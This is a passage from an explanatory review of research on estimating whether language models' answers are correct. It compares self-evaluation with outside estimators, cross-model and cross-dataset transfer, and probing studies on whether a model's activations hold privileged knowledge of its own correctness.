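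Differences between estimators are much larger. In the shown-answer test, Qwen2.5-72B led Llama3-70B by an average of seven points. Within the Gemma3 family, the 27B model classified the 4B model's answers as right or wrong with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for the 4B model itself.

Fine-tuning might erase a model's self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five untrained models judge their own and one another's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge, and on average models did 0.9 points worse on their own answers than on other models' answers. In a smaller comparison between untrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, models instead had a 2.9-point advantage when judging their own answers. A stronger model is the safer choice of estimator.

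### One estimator for many models

If an estimator doesn't have to be the same model as its target, it can learn from several models' answers at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each example included the name of the model that gave the answer. For comparison, they trained a separate Qwen3-8B estimator for each target on about 10,000 of that target's answers. The general estimator had a higher AUROC than the separate estimators for all eight targets, averaging 0.866 against 0.825, and about the same ECE.

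They then tested the estimator on two target models whose answers were not in its training data. The table compares it with an estimator trained on the target model's own answers and with the target model's estimates of its own uncertainty without calibration fine-tuning.

| Target model | Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Target itself, untrained | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on Phi-3-mini's answers | 0.853 | 0.026 |
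| Phi-3-mini | General estimator | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | Target itself, untrained | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained on Qwen3-32B's answers | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-32B | General estimator | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The general estimator ranked a new model's answers at least as well as an estimator trained on that model. Phi-3-mini is the harder test of transfer because its family is absent from the training data, which includes several models related to Qwen3-32B. Compared with asking Qwen3-32B itself, the training mainly improved calibration and raised AUROC by less than two points.

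The researchers checked whether the separate estimators did worse because they had trained too briefly. When both kinds trained until they stopped improving, the general estimator still led on Llama3.1-8B's answers, by 0.912 to 0.894, which rules out training time as the explanation. Some of its lead may still come from the amount of data, because it trained on eight times as many graded answers as each separate estimator.

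These results also apply to closed models, which are often stronger than the open model available to judge them. Kapoor's Mistral result, however, concerns a stronger model judging a weaker one. In Xiao's study, a Qwen3-8B estimator trained only on Qwen2.5-72B's answers judged them with an AUROC of 0.776, well below the 0.838 that the 72B model reached on its own answers after fine-tuning. The general estimator, also built on Qwen3-8B, reached 0.840. A small estimator can therefore match a model nine times its size at judging that model's answers, but here it needed graded answers from other models too.

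Xiao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no fine-tuning. They searched the target's graded answers for the five most similar to the new one and put them in the estimator's prompt. For Gemma3-27B's answers, this raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and cut its ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The method did not help Qwen3-8B, and even with Qwen3-32B it was less accurate and much slower than the general estimator.

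### Moving to a new dataset

All of those tests used MMLU for both training and testing, though with different questions. When Xiao and colleagues applied the MMLU-trained general estimator to TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, practically the same as the 0.895 of an estimator trained on TriviaQA. But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained estimator, so its ranking ability carried over without its calibration, as in Kapoor's programming test.

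The researchers corrected this by setting aside 5% of the TriviaQA data and fitting a smooth curve that converts the estimator's scores into observed rates of correct answers. ECE fell to 0.031, and AUROC stayed at 0.896. Unlike temperature scaling, such a curve can move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. The 5% sample was roughly 700 graded answers, not far below the 1,000 that Kapoor's team found sufficient to train an estimator from scratch. Reusing an estimator therefore saved more computation than grading here, though fewer answers might have been enough to fit the curve.

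Adding TriviaQA to the training data did not fully solve the calibration problem either. On Llama3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers, a general estimator trained on both datasets had a slightly higher AUROC than one trained only on TriviaQA (0.910 vs. 0.905), but also a higher ECE (0.046 vs. 0.029).

### Removing the wording, the answer and the name

To find out what the estimators rely on, Xiao and colleagues retrained them first with only the letter of the chosen option in place of each full response, and then with no answer at all. The table gives AUROC for predicting Llama3.1-8B's correctness on MMLU.

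| Information given to the estimator | Trained on Llama3.1-8B only | General estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

For the general estimator, removing the answer's wording lowered AUROC by about four points, and removing the answer itself lowered it by another seven. The estimator still reached 0.781 with only the question, so most of its improvement over chance did not depend on seeing an answer. The researchers attribute the four-point drop to losing cues in how a model phrases its answer, such as whether it sounds sure. But the full responses averaged 198 tokens and often included reasoning, especially in mathematics, so some of the drop could come from the estimator no longer being able to check that reasoning. This comparison cannot separate the two effects.

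Removing the target model's name had little effect on how well the estimator ranked answers. The researchers tested this with the version that received only the question and the chosen option, so that the estimator could not recognize a model by its style. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847 and ECE stayed at 0.034, although the share of answers the estimator classified correctly dropped from 78.9% to 76.3%. Even without the name, the general estimator ranked answers better than the one trained only on Llama3.1-8B, which had an AUROC of 0.810.

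## What the estimators learn about correctness

Xiao's estimators ranked answers fairly well even when given only the question, so an estimator can be useful without checking any answers. Kapoor and colleagues considered two explanations for how their own estimators work. The estimators may assess whether an answer is correct for the question, recognize topics on which the target model often makes mistakes, or do both.

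They compare this to an English speaker whose friend Alice dabbles in many languages. The English speaker keeps a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each one. When Alice talks, the English speaker can recognize the language by its sound and use her error rate to guess how likely a mistake is, without understanding a word. Learning the languages would be much harder but would give better predictions.

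An estimator can score well just by looking up the average accuracy for each type of question. Suppose Alice says 100 sentences in French, 90 of them correct, and 100 in Hungarian, 60 of them correct. A listener who assigns 0.9 to every French sentence and 0.6 to every Hungarian one has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.70, but can't tell a correct French sentence from a wrong one. Kapoor's estimators with the drift penalty have a similar average AUROC, 71.6%, so we can't tell from such scores which explanation is right. The even results across MMLU's supercategories are some evidence against a pure lookup, since the training data had almost no social science. But an estimator could also have learned a broader rule, such as that answers about obscure things are often wrong.

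### Training on wrong answers

To separate the two explanations, Kapoor's team altered the training data. They kept each question and the label for whether the model had answered it correctly, but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect option. A question about the capital of France might come with the answer "Lyon" and the label "correct", because the model had originally answered "Paris". An estimator trained on this data can learn to link questions to error rates, but it cannot learn to check answers. If estimators normally learn only error rates, replacing the answers should make no difference.

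Across three instruction-tuned models, LoRA + Prompt trained on the wrong answers did about as well as Probe, and much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the original answers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that linking question content to error rates works moderately well but cannot fully explain the estimators' predictions.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret because part of it may come from a mismatch between the fine-tuning and test data. Kapoor and colleagues describe replacing answers only in the fine-tuning data, so the test answers were presumably still the model's own. An estimator trained only on wrong answers would then have had to judge a mixture of right and wrong ones. This would be harmless if it had learned to ignore the answer. But wrong options look most obviously wrong on easy questions, which the model usually gets right. The altered data could therefore have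 taught the estimator to treat an implausible answer as a sign of success, which would make it less accurate on the model's own answers.

Xiao's experiment avoids the problem by removing the answers from both training and testing. The estimator still ranked answers much worse without them, even compared with a version that received only the letter of the chosen option. A letter carries no tone or hesitation, so the version with the letter probably did better because it judged the option itself, which supports Kapoor's conclusion.

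### Generic sentence embeddings

To test where the estimators' information about correctness comes from, Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on text embeddings from OpenAI and from sBERT, a small model. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers did about as well as Probe at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B answered correctly. LoRA + Prompt did much better than Probe and the embedding classifiers.

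An embedding model has no access to the target model's activations, so if it predicts mistakes as well as Probe does, Probe's success is not evidence that those activations hold special information about the model's own correctness. Kapoor and colleagues concluded from this comparison, and from Mistral 7B's success in judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers, that the estimates are probably not model-specific.

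Kapoor's team contrast this with two earlier papers, Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) and Burns and colleagues' *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Both found that a model's hidden activations can predict truthfulness. Kapoor's team read both papers as arguing that models identify correct answers through internal representations of truth, which might be unique to a model evaluating its own output.

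Kapoor's results count against a representation of truth that works only, or best, on the model's own answers, but not against internal representations of truth in general. A model could have one that works equally well on statements from any source, in which case Mistral 7B should be able to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers too.

The weakness of Probe, which used only the last layer, also limits the embedding comparison. In a similar comparison, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that activations did have an advantage. They trained two classifiers to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer a question correctly, one on the model's activations and the other on sBERT embeddings of the question. With only 22.7 million parameters, sBERT can hold little factual knowledge, so Seo and colleagues treat its score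 as a measure of how well correctness can be predicted from the question alone. The table gives AUROC for three sets of factual questions. In the "new domains" rows, the test questions come from subject areas that were not in the training data, and for Mintaka the researchers also removed questions with only two possible answers.

| Dataset | Test questions | sBERT embeddings | LLaMA-3-8B activations |
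|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same domains | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel | New domains | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | Same domains | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka | New domains | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain | Same domains | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain | New domains | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, sBERT reached 0.83 largely because LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy varies greatly between domains, just as Alice's does between languages. Most of this advantage disappeared when the domains changed. Flawed answer keys can also make mistakes predictable. Seo and colleagues give the example of Daniel Bernoulli, whose only accepted field is physics. A grader would mark other correct answers wrong, and a classifier could learn to predict this.

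The activations kept a lead of 7 to 13 points in new domains. Seo and colleagues attribute this remaining lead to self-awareness, but LLaMA-3-8B also encodes the meaning of questions better than sBERT does. Its activations may indicate that a question concerns an obscure person, for example. The activations of any model of similar size could indicate this too, so a fairer comparison would use another large language model in place of sBERT.

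Seo and colleagues also criticize SelfAware, the dataset on which Kapoor's estimators gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions, because its labels are the same for every model. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable however much a model has learned about mountains. An estimator can therefore give such questions lower confidence just by recognizing their type, which fits the second of Kapoor's two explanations.

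### Recall and truth

A signal that comes from the model's activations may still not show whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly give Chicago as the place he studied, but may also wrongly give it as his birthplace. Both Obama answers draw on the same association, so the model's activations could look much the same.

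The researchers turned 12,293 facts from the public database Wikidata into unfinished sentences and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B complete them. They then blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far its predictions shifted. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

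| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

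Unassociated errors were easy to detect, and page views, which involve no language model, worked almost as well as activations. Much of the task is therefore telling famous subjects from obscure ones. Associated errors were much harder to detect, partly because they are defined as errors that resemble correct recall. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation. The activations still did better than chance on associated errors, so they seem to hold some information about correctness beyond recall.

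Associated errors are most common on popular subjects. They made up 1% of LLaMA-3-8B's responses about the least-viewed group of subjects and 14% of those about the most-viewed group, where they accounted for about three in ten errors. An average AUROC over all errors can hide this weakness, especially if the test has many obscure subjects.

Fine-tuning did not remove the difficulty. Cheang's team trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions it had answered wrongly and still answer those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. But it refused 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it could not distinguish these two groups. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to them.

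However, a model that decides whether to refuse has only the question, whereas Kapoor's estimators also receive a proposed answer. If that answer gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago, it might activate a conflicting association with Honolulu. It might also activate the association that caused the mistake and lead the model to accept its own error. A different model that knows the subject better could catch it.

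### Privileged knowledge

A model has privileged knowledge if its internal states contain information about its own correctness that an outside model cannot recover. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to Kapoor's conclusion in *Masked by Consensus*. They argue that earlier comparisons could have missed privileged knowledge because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models they tested succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

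Suppose a probe could predict from Gemma's activations exactly which questions Gemma will answer correctly. If Gemma and Llama both succeed or both fail on 80% of questions, the probe would also predict Llama's result correctly on those questions, despite containing no information about Llama. It would be wrong about Llama on the other 20%, where only one model succeeds. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at those questions separately.

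They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and later added the larger Qwen3-32B. For each target model, they trained linear probes on activations from either the target or another model, recorded at the last token of the question, to predict whether the target would answer correctly. They trained all probes on the full range of questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have predicted the other model's success and reversed it. The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) for the target's own activations minus the AUC for those of the best outside model, averaged over layers.

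| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On disagreements in the factual question sets TriviaQA and HotpotQA, every model's own activations had a small but statistically significant advantage. On Mintaka, a third factual set, the advantage was significant only for Llama-3.1-8B in this comparison, though it had been significant for all three smaller models before the researchers added Qwen3-32B. There was no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematics problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends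 on what a particular model can retrieve from memory.

The results for individual layers fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. Cheang's team likewise found that information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers. At the best layer, the advantage on TriviaQA disagreements was between 0.012 and 0.081.

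Much of the probes' signal came from familiarity with the people and things in a question, as it did in Cheang's study. Ashuach's team reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list, and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On the three factual datasets, the new probes achieved 54% to 75% of the original probes' improvement over chance.

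The advantage on disagreements also overstates how useful a model's own activations are. In the example above, the probe on Gemma's activations did worse than chance on disagreements because it was tracking Gemma's success. A milder form of this problem probably lowers the scores of real outside probes, so part of the measured gap does not come from better prediction by the target's activations. The gap is still evidence of model-specific information, but some of that information is specific to the outside model. The absolute scores were low too. The percentages that Ashuach and colleagues report beside the differences imply that on TriviaQA disagreements Gemma's own activations had an AUC of about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the best outside model.

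These results qualify Kapoor's conclusion by suggesting that a model's activations hold some information about its factual correctness that other models lack, so uncertainty is not entirely independent of the model. But Ashuach's probes used frozen activations and only the question, while Kapoor's LoRA + Prompt changes the activations and also receives the answer. An outside model that receives the answer can compare it with its own knowledge, which is most useful where the two models disagree.

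Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition of privileged knowledge in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They count information as privileged only if an observer who knows both the model's input and output cannot reliably recover it. Ashuach's outside models never saw the output, so some of the information they missed might not be privileged under this definition.

A difference in general strength, like the seven points between Xiao's two largest models, probably matters more in choosing an estimator than this small advantage, which mostly disappeared across all questions.
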